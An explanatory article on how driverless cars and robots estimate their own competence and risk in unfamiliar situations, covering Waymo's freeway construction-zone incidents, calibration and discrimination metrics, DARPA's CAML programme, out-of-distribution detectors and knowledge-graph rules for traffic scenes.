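# How AI systems estimate their own competence and risk in unfamiliar situations

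## What competence and risk estimates are, and how they are tested

Driverless cars, mobile robots and software agents meet situations that their designers did not plan for. A competence estimate is a number or label that gives a system's chance of carrying out a particular task to a particular standard. The system may compute the estimate itself, or separate software may do so. A risk estimate also takes into account how serious the consequences of failure would be. Research on these estimates goes under several names, including competency assessment, proficiency self-assessment and machine self-confidence. Most of it concerns whether a machine can detect that it is about to fail early enough for it, or a person, to do something else.

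On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis drove into a stretch of U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California, that was closed for construction. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on 11 November by barring the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

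Similar incidents in May had already led Waymo to pause freeway rides and make corrective changes, and the rides resumed gradually from late July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, based on the recall documents. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the cars drove past ramp-closure signs in some of the construction-zone incidents.

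These accounts describe what the cars did but not what the software computed as the cars approached the closures, so they cannot show which of two faults occurred. The rule for acting on the estimate needs repair if the software detected a problem and the car drove on anyway, while the estimate itself needs repair if the software detected no problem.

### Competence, confidence, familiarity and risk

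Whether the cars were incompetent depends on who sets the standard. Waymo pointed out that there were no injuries or collisions. The Department of Motor Vehicles objected to cars repeatedly entering zones where construction workers and equipment were present. In all eleven incidents in the recall documents, the cars met Waymo's standard but not the department's.

A risk estimate depends as much on the conditions it covers as on the standard it is compared with. Sataua also reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. That figure is an average over mostly ordinary driving, so it can be accurate even if the same cars handle freeway closures badly. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), cautions in the same article that Waymo keeps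 changing its software and vehicles, so many of those miles may have been driven by cars that differ from today's.

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, turn this into a formal scheme. An agent $\mathcal{A}$ (the algorithms, models and data that make the decisions) works in a context $C$ (hardware, surroundings, starting state) and produces outcomes $O$. An evaluator, who may be a user, an engineer, a regulator or a monitoring program, compares those outcomes with a standard $\Sigma$. When the standard is a plain pass or fail, the competence estimate is a probability:

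$$\hat p = P(O \text{ meets } \Sigma \mid \mathcal{A},\, C,\, \text{task})$$

Their running example is a doughnut delivery truck that has to cross a road network without meeting a motorcycle gang that steals doughnuts. "The truck is good at deliveries" is too vague to be a useful competence statement. A usable one specifies the task and conditions, such as "on this road network, the truck can avoid the gang over 80 km, with a 200 kg load, at no more than 50 km/h, while the roadside sensors stay between 0 and 30 °C." *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues) defines proficiency in much the same way and makes the time limit explicit, since a robot that fills a bin an hour late may not have done the task.

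Competence in this sense differs from confidence in a single output. A neural network may label one camera image "traffic cone" with a score of 98%, but that score applies only to that image. A car can still drive safely if it misreads a cone in one frame and corrects itself in the next, and it can label every cone correctly but plan an unsafe path between them.

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input is unlike the training data. It measures familiarity, but people often treat the result as an estimate of competence, which is different. Israelsen and colleagues note that a truck able to deliver doughnuts can deliver bread or medical supplies about as well, since the cargo does not change the difficulty. But the same truck, carrying doughnuts on the same roads, may do badly when asked to save fuel or avoid every pothole if its designers never allowed for those demands. A system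 can also fail in situations it has met before. Waymo's cars encountered freeway closures in May and the company corrected for them, but the cars were still entering them in the autumn.

Risk brings in the cost of failure. In its simplest form it is a sum over the possible bad outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$R = \sum_k P(\text{outcome } k) \times \text{cost}_k$$

Suppose a car has a 99% chance of correctly passing an obstacle at walking pace in an empty car park, and a 99% chance of correctly passing a road crew at freeway speed. The competence estimates are equal, but the risk is much higher on the freeway because a failure there could kill someone. California's regulator reasoned this way when it called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" although no one had yet been hurt. An evaluator can combine chance and severity by summing expected harms, or may instead refuse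 any plan in which the chance of a death exceeds some limit, whatever the average harm.

### Chance, missing knowledge and the time of the estimate

An estimate of 50% can mean that the outcome is random. If a gang picks one of two roads at random each night, a better record of its habits will not reveal which road it will take tonight. The same estimate can also reflect a lack of knowledge, as when a truck has never been driven or tested in snow. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic. The distinction matters in practice because a few test drives, or a question to someone who knows the road, can remove epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

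A probability on its own does not show which sort is behind it. *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), an announcement from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, illustrates this with two imaginary self-driving cars. A passenger has to choose one for a rainy night. The first distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy in such weather and has done so more than 1,000 times. The second is 99% accurate but has done so fewer than 100 times.

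If the first car's record is 900 correct out of 1,000 and the second's is 99 out of 100, and the occasions were independent and alike, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 92% for the first car and from about 95% to nearly 100% for the second. The second car is therefore still the better choice, despite its short record. But a short record can easily miss a rare hazard. A hazard that occurs on one trip in a hundred has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 trips, compared with about a 1 in 23,000 chance of never appearing in 1,000. The confidence interval does not account for this, because it assumes that tonight resembles the nights in the record, and that assumption is in doubt in an unfamiliar situation.

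The time at which someone makes the estimate also changes what it can be good for. Norton and colleagues and Israelsen and colleagues both separate assessment before, during and after a task:

- **Before the task**, a dispatcher can use the estimate to send the truck, delay it or cancel the run. The estimate has to rest on models, simulations or earlier trips.
- **During the task**, news of a closed road can lower the estimate while there is still time to turn round. Real observations of this trip now replace some of the assumptions.
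- **After the task**, the assessment helps to decide whether the truck needs new software or hardware. It comes too late to prevent the failure, but it supplies the record from which later estimates can learn.

Comparisons between methods should separate detecting a failure after it happens from predicting it. A robot arm that detects a dropped cup once the cup is on the floor may score close to 100% at judging its own success, but that score doesn't measure whether it could have predicted the drop.

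### How to test an estimate

An agent's high estimate of its chance of success is not evidence that the chance is high. Israelsen and colleagues compare the danger with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are poor at something overrate themselves because they lack the knowledge to recognize their poor performance. A machine can also overrate itself, because its estimate often comes from the same model of the task as its plan, so an error in the model can make both wrong. To test the estimates, evaluators record them, let the system attempt the tasks, and compare the estimates with the results.

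For each task $i$ out of $n$, $p_i$ is the estimated chance that the system succeeds, and $y_i$ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

**Calibration** is agreement between stated chances and observed frequencies. For example, a system should succeed on about 70% of the tasks with an estimate of 70%. The crudest check subtracts the observed success rate from the average estimate, $\bar p - \bar y$, and a positive result indicates overconfidence. This check can miss large errors, because estimates that are too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones can cancel out.

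**Expected calibration error** (ECE) avoids most of the cancelling. The tester sorts the tasks into $B$ bands by their estimates, finds the gap between mean estimate $\bar p_b$ and success rate $\bar y_b$ in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of tasks $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\bigr|$$

Zero is perfect. The result depends on how the tester draws the bands.

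**Discrimination** is the ability to put the tasks that will succeed above those that will fail. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or **AUROC**. Its plain meaning is easier than its name: pick one success and one failure at random, and ask how often the success had the higher estimate, with a tie counting as half. For $n_1$ successes and $n_0$ failures,

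$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[p_i=p_j]\Bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the estimates counts, so halving every one of them leaves the AUROC as it was.

The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome:

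$$\text{Brier} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Israelsen and colleagues stress that it does not measure how well the system performs the task. A robot that usually fails can get an excellent score if it predicts its failures accurately.

**Correlation** measures how closely estimates and outcomes rise and fall together along a straight line, from −1 to 1:

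$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2\;\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

As an example, three predictors estimate a system's chance of success on each of ten tasks, and the system succeeds at five. The first predictor gives 50% every time. The second gives 90% to each of the five successes and 80% to each of the five failures. The third gives 80% to five tasks, of which the system succeeds at four, and 20% to the other five, of which it succeeds at one.

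| Predictor | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | undefined |
| 90% for successes, 80% for failures | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.325 | 1 |
| 80% or 20%, wrong side once each way | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.6 |

The first predictor is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among the tasks, because its estimates never vary. Its correlation is undefined for the same reason. The second predictor ranks the tasks perfectly, with the success getting the higher number in all 25 pairings of a success with a failure. But its estimates are too high, since they imply eight or nine successes out of ten and only five occurred. Its ECE of 0.45 is the average of a gap of 0.1 on the successes and a gap of 0.8 on the failures. Grouping all ten tasks into one band from 80% to 100% lowers the ECE to 0.35, even though the estimates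 are the same.

The Brier column may look odd, because it places the predictor that cannot rank (0.25) ahead of the one that ranks perfectly (0.325). The score splits into three parts, and the split accounts for the order. If $g$ runs over the groups of tasks with the same estimate, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_g \tfrac{n_g}{n}(p_g-\bar y_g)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_g \tfrac{n_g}{n}(\bar y_g-\bar y)^2}_{\text{separation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{difficulty}}$$

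For the second predictor, this gives 0.325 − 0.25 + 0.25. Separating successes from failures lowers its score by the largest possible amount, 0.25, but miscalibration raises it by 0.325. For the third predictor, the formula gives 0 − 0.09 + 0.25.

Still, most engineers would rather start with the second predictor than the first. Once they have seen some outcomes, they can relabel 90% as "will succeed" and 80% as "will fail", and the Brier score falls to 0. Relabelling cannot do this for the first predictor, because it always gives the same estimate. Standard recalibration methods stretch or squeeze the scale but keep the order, so they cannot add discrimination without further information. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich trained a second model on four features to correct a robot's first self-assessment, and tested it on simulated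 navigation and on a manipulation task with a real robot arm. It matched two standard recalibration methods on ECE, and reached very high AUROC in cases where the first assessment's AUROC was much lower.

Correlation can mislead in this field. The second predictor has a correlation of 1 even though it overstates the success rate by 35 percentage points. Researchers also sometimes correlate average estimates with average success across conditions, such as clear, wet and snowy roads. Averaging removes the variation between individual tasks, so the correlation can be high even when the estimate is almost useless for predicting how the next trip will go.

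The choice of test tasks can make an estimate look better than it is on any of these measures. If a test set includes clear-weather drives that always succeed and blizzard drives that always fail, an estimate that only detects snow will get a high AUROC on those drives. Estimates for very safe systems are hard to test because failures are rare. A success estimate of 99.99% implies one failure in 10,000 tasks, and a few hundred trials are too few to distinguish it from 99.9%. An estimate that is well calibrated on familiar roads may also be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar ones, so a test that leaves out unfamiliar conditions provides little evidence about calibration there.

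### DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme

Much of the current vocabulary developed around one military research programme, Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), which DARPA announced in January 2019. DARPA objected that learning systems could work well in conditions like those of their training, yet give users no warning when rain or poor light made them perform worse. According to DARPA's *CAML*, systems were to have knowledge of four things: the abilities they had learned, the conditions in which they had learned them, the resulting strategies, and the situations in which those strategies apply.

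DARPA's call for proposals, *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, divided the work into four parts. The first was a memory of the conditions a system had met. The second was a way to summarise the system's behaviour as general rules, such as driving slowly on a dirt road. The third was to combine these into statements about expected performance that a person could understand, and the fourth was to demonstrate the result on military platforms. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* lists contracts totalling $20.9 million for SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne and BAE Systems, covering three years of research and one year of demonstrations.

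Little has been published about the programme's results. DARPA's page marks it as complete but reports none. A Pentagon listing, DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), repeats the aims. According to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*, BAE Systems, which worked with MIT, said its first software release could detect an environment the system had not been trained for. This checks familiarity, which is only a first step towards estimating competence.

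The main published figures also come from BAE Systems. Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, trained a neural network to judge the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car, which had to manoeuvre around anything within 8 metres. They generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. A second system learned which conditions affected the network's accuracy and which internal activation patterns, or "strategies", usually went with each condition. A mismatch between strategy and condition, such as a sunny-day strategy used in the dark, was itself a warning.

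CAML asked its contractors for four measures, and Planer and Sierchio report second-year figures for three:

- **Coverage**, whether the assessor identifies the conditions that influence competence, was above 95%.
- **Correctness**, here the share of trials in which the assessor predicted the network's strategy, was 90% for a single strategy and 100% for the likely spread of strategies.
- **Fidelity**, the accuracy of the predicted performance level, was 80% with a coarse summary of conditions and 99% with the full description.
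- **Reliability**, whether the system keeps to the level that its operator requires, has a definition in the paper and no figure.

These numbers are high, but they come from one simulator and are hard to compare with other results. Planer and Sierchio say that they computed fidelity with the Brier score, where 0 is best, but they do not explain how a Brier score becomes 99%. They report no AUROC and no separate result for kinds of weather new to the assessor. They also do not report the network's overall success rate, so a reader cannot work out how well a constant forecast, like the first predictor in the table, would have scored on the same images.

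## Judging whether a situation is familiar

BAE Systems' check for environments an AI was not trained in is an example of out-of-distribution detection. A detector scores how much each new input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score can be based on the distance to stored examples, a statistical model of the training data, or disagreement among several networks.

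Most detectors compare feature vectors rather than raw images, because two photographs of the same corridor taken a step apart can differ in almost every pixel. A neural network turns each image into a feature vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that tend to be close for similar scenes. The detector can therefore only pick up differences that the network has learned to represent.

### Distance to stored examples

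The nearest-neighbour method stores feature vectors from the training data. For a new input, the system computes the feature vector, measures its distance to every stored vector, and takes the smallest distance as the score. Many versions average the distances to several neighbours, so that one odd stored example matters less. Engineers can set the threshold for calling an input unfamiliar by using familiar inputs left out of the store, for instance at the score that 95% of those inputs fall below.

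Comparing a new situation with stored examples needs no extra training, but memory and search time grow with the number of examples. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) stored 450 vectors of 8,192 numbers each to check what a simulated robot arm was facing at the start of a task. Each check takes about 3.7 million multiplications, which is little work for a modern processor. A car company with millions of stored images would need a smaller sample or an approximate search.

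Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored examples with a summary of them. Detectors have used it since 2018, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the usual form for a network that sorts images into classes:

$$d(x)=\min_c\,\bigl(e(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\bigl(e(x)-\mu_c\bigr)$$

Here $e(x)$ is the feature vector of the new input, $\mu_c$ is the average vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together in the training data. The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data hardly vary. The system stores only one average per class and one matrix, so the computation needed for a check does not depend on the number of training examples.

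### Likelihood under a density model

A density model estimates how densely the training data cluster around a given point, and points with low density count as unfamiliar. One common kind is the normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible transformation from the training data to random noise. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) run a robot's latest observation through such a flow and use the squared length of the resulting noise vector to score how unfamiliar the observation is. Unfamiliar observations should give longer vectors than familiar ones.

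The developer has to train the extra model, but each check is then quick. Xu and colleagues measured 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per time step on one graphics processor. A rule-based reasoner can also weigh density estimates against other facts.

Random network distillation is a related method that measures unfamiliarity without estimating a density. Developers give one network fixed random weights and train a second to reproduce its outputs on familiar data. The two networks' outputs then match closely for inputs like the training data and tend to differ more for others. The size of the difference is the unfamiliarity score.

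### Disagreement among networks

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks tend to produce similar outputs where the training data tightly constrain the answer, and their outputs may differ elsewhere. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from a single network by running the same input many times and switching off a new random share of the network's units each time.

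The outputs can vary for two reasons, and a standard formula separates them. With $M$ networks (or $M$ dropout runs) that give class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$,

$$\underbrace{H\Bigl(\tfrac1M\sum_{m} p_m\Bigr)}_{\text{total uncertainty}}=\underbrace{\tfrac1M\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{average within each network}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

where $H$ is entropy, which is 0 for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split between two labels. Suppose two networks have to label an object as a person or a cone. If both give 50% to each label, the total is 1 bit and the disagreement is 0, which is the pattern of a blurred image. If one gives 100% to "person" and the other 100% to "cone", the average is again an even split and the total is again 1 bit, but all of it is now disagreement. Disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could remove.

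These methods take the most computation to run. An ensemble of five takes about five times the training, memory and computation of one network. Dropout needs only one trained network, but it repeats the computation for every sample. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their robot tests partly for this reason. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection for general-purpose robot arms, found that drawing ten possible actions from a control model at each step instead of one made one model 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower, even with the samples computed in parallel.

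### How well the scores detect unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually test detectors on a mix of images from the training source and elsewhere. *COMBOOD* (2026) reports that, among methods that leave the trained network unchanged, nearest-neighbour distance did best on OpenOOD, a shared benchmark. *RankOOD* (2025) gives error rates for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At a threshold with a 95% true-positive rate, nearest-neighbour distance had a false-positive rate of 24% when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, such as handwritten digits and textures, and 34% when they were other everyday photographs. The false-positive rates for Mahalanobis distance were 32% and 50%.

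The harder case often matters more for a robot, which is more likely to encounter a slightly altered street than a picture of handwriting. Researchers are still improving the scores for this case. *MahaVar* (2026) also scores an image by how much its distances to the different classes vary, and it had the best results on the similar-image tests of ImageNet, a larger benchmark.

Results for dropout and ensembles depend heavily on the data. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) compared detectors on brain signals from people imagining movement. Dropout did best on two datasets, with median AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.74, and ensembles did best on a third, with 0.69. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested dropout on CT scans of cancer patients, where the unfamiliar scans were taken with different scanner settings. Its average AUROC was between 0.45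 and 0.52 for each of the four outcomes their models predicted, which is no better than guessing.

Li and colleagues trace such failures to the scores themselves. They trained a network to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had not required features that separate dogs from cats. Having too many features can also hurt detection. When the researchers kept only the features that best separated a particular unfamiliar set from the training images, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one unfamiliar set did worse on others, and designers do not know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input a system will encounter.

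Disagreement between networks becomes less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as training data accumulate. The networks that fit the data become more alike, so they disagree less on all inputs, including those that are still unfamiliar. Li and colleagues showed this with a small model that sorts images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, which got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs when it had more training data.

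A more accurate density model can also be worse at detecting unfamiliar data. In an example from Li and colleagues, the familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An exact model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same unfamiliarity score, although the unfamiliar values are mostly above 0. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives larger values higher scores, and its AUROC is 0.92.

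### Turning familiarity into a competence estimate

Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, built two methods that go from familiarity to a statement about competence. The first assumes that nobody has told the robot anything about where it works well. A small image network turns the current camera view into a feature vector, and the system finds the distance $D$ to the nearest environment in its memory. It converts the distance into a score between 0 and 1:

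$$P(\text{known})=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{S^2}\right)$$

The constant $S$ controls how quickly the score falls with distance. Burghouts and colleagues measured how far each of many scenes from MIT Places, a database of photographs of places, was from its nearest neighbour. These neighbours were often related but different places, such as a park and a forest, so the researchers chose $S$ to give a score of 0.5 at the average distance, $\bar D$. This makes $S=\bar D/\sqrt{\ln 2}$, or about $1.2\,\bar D$. A view at half the average distance then scores 0.84, and one at twice the average scores 0.06.

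The robot starts with an empty memory and a score of 0. Whenever the score is below a preset threshold, it asks a person whether it is competent in this place and stores the answer with the feature vector. Otherwise, it reuses the answer for the nearest stored place. The result is between 0 and 1 if that place is labeled "competent" and between 0 and −1 if it is labeled "incompetent".

Burghouts and colleagues call this result P(competent). A value of 0.9 means that the place looks very much like one where a person judged the robot competent, not that the robot has a 90% chance of success there. Two corridors can get the same value even if the robot finds 99% of the people in one and 70% in the other, as long as the person approves both. The calibration uses MIT Places to set what counts as a typical distance, and it uses no data on whether the robot succeeds.

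Their second method starts from statements that an expert supplies in advance, such as "not competent in nature environments". The system has to work out whether the current view falls under the statement, and it does so through a list of known types of place:

1. It measures how much the current view looks like each type, using the image network.
2. It measures how close the name of each type is to the word "nature", using word2vec, a method that places words near each other when people use them in similar contexts.
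3. It scales the two kinds of distance so that both have the same average.
4. It combines the two similarities for each type and keeps the highest result as P(incompetent).

A type of place raises P(incompetent) only if the scene looks like it and its name is close in meaning to the expert's word, here "nature". A computer desk looks like an office, but "office" is far from "nature". "Forest" is close to "nature", but the desk looks nothing like a forest, so P(incompetent) is near 0. A park looks somewhat like a forest, so its P(incompetent) is about 0.5. The robot therefore has some guidance before it has visited anywhere. But closeness between words depends on how people write, and it does not necessarily match what makes a place difficult for a camera. A low P(incompetent) also does not show that the robot is competent, since the expert may not have mentioned offices.

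Burghouts and colleagues tested the system on finding people in camera images that a robot had recorded while driving through an office building. At the first corridor the system had no memory, so it asked a person whether it was competent there. The person answered that it was, because people in the corridor stood upright in clear view. The system then recognised further stretches of corridor without asking. At the lab room it asked again, and the person answered that it was not competent, because people were sitting or leaning and desks and chairs partly hid them. When the robot covered the same route a second time, the system recognised both kinds of place and needed no help.

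This demonstration of the first method used one recorded route, and Burghouts and colleagues report no error rates for the people detector or the competence estimates. The second pass went through places already in memory, so it mainly shows that the system can retrieve a stored answer. The only evidence that an answer carries over to a new place comes from the further corridors on the first pass, which closely resembled the one the person had judged.

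### Why familiarity is not competence

On the second pass the lab room was familiar, but the robot was still bad at finding people there. It had the right answer only because a person had supplied it as a label. Without such labels, a familiarity score would have treated the lab room and the corridor alike.

The distance may also depend on features that have little to do with the task. New paint and different lighting could change a corridor's feature vector a lot while leaving the people in it easy to see, and a chair that hides a person might barely change the vector. The image network that Burghouts and colleagues used had learned to give similar vectors to places of the same type, but people can be easy or hard to see in any type of place.

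*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that engineers should judge a safety monitor by whether it catches wrong outputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) builds on this for aircraft that find the runway by camera. It separates three checks. The first tests whether the aircraft is within its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. The second tests whether the image resembles the training data, and the third looks for signs that the model's output is wrong. The model can still outline the runway wrongly when the first two checks pass.

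Zhu and colleagues measured how often unfamiliar inputs lead to failure. They ran OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on ten simulated tasks. In 1,400 runs, they changed the background, camera view, instruction wording, lighting, image noise, object layout or the robot's starting position. The robot succeeded in 751 of these runs, so predicting failure in every unfamiliar situation would have been wrong more than half the time. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% for a new object layout to 77.5% for a new camera view.

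Nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.82 at separating changed inputs from unchanged ones. A classifier that had seen examples of the seven kinds of change reached 0.95. The classifier's alarms at the start of the 1,400 changed runs compare with the outcomes as follows:

| | Robot failed | Robot succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm (1,184 runs) | 604 | 580 | 51% |
| No alarm (216 runs) | 45 | 171 | 21% |

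Runs with an alarm failed more than twice as often as the others, partly because the classifier detected every camera change, the most harmful kind, but only 61% of layout changes, the least harmful. But the alarm also sounded in 77% of the successful runs. Its AUROC for predicting failure is about 0.58, while the underlying score has an AUROC of 0.95 for distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar situations. This was a hard test of the alarm because all 1,400 runs were unfamiliar by design, and it would probably perform better on a mixture that included ordinary runs.

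The cancer models of Zhao and colleagues show a similar gap. The researchers measured accuracy as the share of patient pairs that a model ranks correctly by risk, so guessing scores 0.5. A change in the scanner's exposure time was equally easy to detect in the models for two different outcomes (AUROC of about 0.65 for each), but it reduced one model's accuracy from 0.89 to 0.59 and the other's only from 0.64 to 0.60. Across all 16 combinations of outcome and scanner change, the correlation between how detectable a change was and how much it reduced accuracy was 0.26, and the rank correlation was 0.05.

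A detector can also miss a failure because it relies on the same faulty model as the robot. Some detectors use a learned model to predict the state that a planned movement will lead to, then check whether that state is familiar. If the model underestimates the movement's effect, the predicted state stays close to familiar ones and the detector accepts it, even though the real state will be far from them. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) derives a mathematical condition under which every movement in a certain range passes the check despite a large prediction error.

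### When there are no failure records

The main argument for familiarity scores is that they need no examples of failure. Xu and colleagues point out that even a simple task, such as placing a square on a peg, can fail in many ways. The gripper may miss the square, drop it early or late, or leave it tilted. A developer can't collect examples of every failure, and causing failures on purpose can damage the robot. Successful runs are much easier to obtain, and the developer can fit a familiarity score to them and set the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of similar successful runs would cross it.

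Xu and colleagues tested several such scores on simulated and real robot arms. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures. Guessing gives 50% on this measure. The best score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy a developer could expect, because a developer must choose one score before knowing which will do best. The score based on a normalizing flow was the most consistent.

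*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) also used only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. A simple familiarity score, the distance to the nearest cluster of past observations, raised an alarm in 76% of the runs that succeeded. Random network distillation had a balanced accuracy of 67%. The researchers then added a measure of how scattered the robot's possible next actions were, and raised an alarm only when the observations were unfamiliar and the actions were also uncertain. This increased balanced accuracy to 78%, with alarms in 91% of failed runs and 35% of successful ones. When either sign was enough to raise an alarm, the system caught every failure but also raised alarms in 95% of successful runs.

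Familiarity scores are less useful for robots that are meant to take on new tasks, since nearly everything such a robot does is unfamiliar in some way. *SAFE* tested several of these scores on general-purpose robot models, using examples of both failed and successful runs. Even with the failed runs included, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on new tasks ranged from 0.53 to 0.84 across four combinations of model and test. The average AUROC of random network distillation fell from 0.75 on tasks it had seen to 0.66 on new ones.

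The threshold is also limited, because its guarantee about false alarms covers only runs like those used to set it. Xu and colleagues had a real robot fold a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar spatula beside it, and in another task they replaced the usual white or grey towel with a green one. With thresholds set under ordinary conditions, most scores raised far too many alarms, in some cases on nearly every successful run. They note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and might count as failures, depending on who sets the standard. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but someone must first let the robot work in those conditions and judge the results.

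## Knowledge graphs that reason about what a model does not know

A familiarity score can cross the same threshold for a green towel and a dangerous vehicle, without showing why. Engineers usually state in words what a system must be able to do. In *D3.3 Report on final AI algorithm development*, Aranjuelo, Arnautovic and colleagues (2025) give the example of navigating urban intersections in Germany, and note that good test results do not ensure that a system meets such a requirement. A knowledge graph describes the situation in similar terms, as vehicles, lanes and crossings, so software can apply experts' rules to it. Burghouts and colleagues compared one expert statement at a time with a camera view, whereas rules over a knowledge graph can combine facts about several objects and their relations.

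### How a graph stores a traffic scene

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made of two things and the relation between them. Luettin, Monka and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Knowledge Graph-based Methods for Automated Driving*, give the example (Albert Einstein, WinnerOf, Nobel Prize). Suppose an automated car is driving in the right-hand lane of a two-way street. A dashed line separates its lane from the oncoming one, and a cardboard box lies 15 metres ahead. The graph could hold these facts:

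- (car, is on, right lane)
- (box, is on, right lane)
- (box, distance ahead of car, 15 m)
- (line 1, left edge of, right lane)
- (line 1, type, dashed)

The ontology defines which types of things and relations the graph may contain. For example, it might define boxes as artificial objects and artificial objects as physical objects, and allow only physical objects to be "on" a lane. A rule about physical objects then applies to boxes without a separate rule.

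Van der Ploeg, Braat and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting the Dots*, wrote rules of this kind for a simulated car. In simplified notation, where ∧ means "and", one of them is

$$\text{LaneMarking}(x)\;\wedge\;\text{type}(x)=\text{dashed}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{acceptableToCross}(\text{car},x)$$

A program called a reasoner searches the graph for anything that meets the conditions. Here it finds line 1 and adds a fact that no sensor measured: the car may cross line 1.

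Traffic rules have exceptions, so van der Ploeg and colleagues gave each rule a priority. If several rules apply, the planner uses only the conclusion with the highest priority:

| Priority | Condition | Acceptable to cross? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The line is solid | No |
| 0 | The line is dashed | Yes |
| 1 | The line is dashed and on the left of the car's lane | No |
| 2 | The same, with an object less than 20 m ahead | Yes |
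| 3 | The same line, with an oncoming vehicle less than 50 m away in the left lane | No |
| 4 | The line is dashed and a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is crossing the road | No |

When the box is 15 metres ahead, the rule with priority 2 applies and the car may cross the line to pass it. If an oncoming vehicle appears 40 metres away, the rule with priority 3 overrides that conclusion until the vehicle has gone by. An engineer can later look up which rule determined the car's action.

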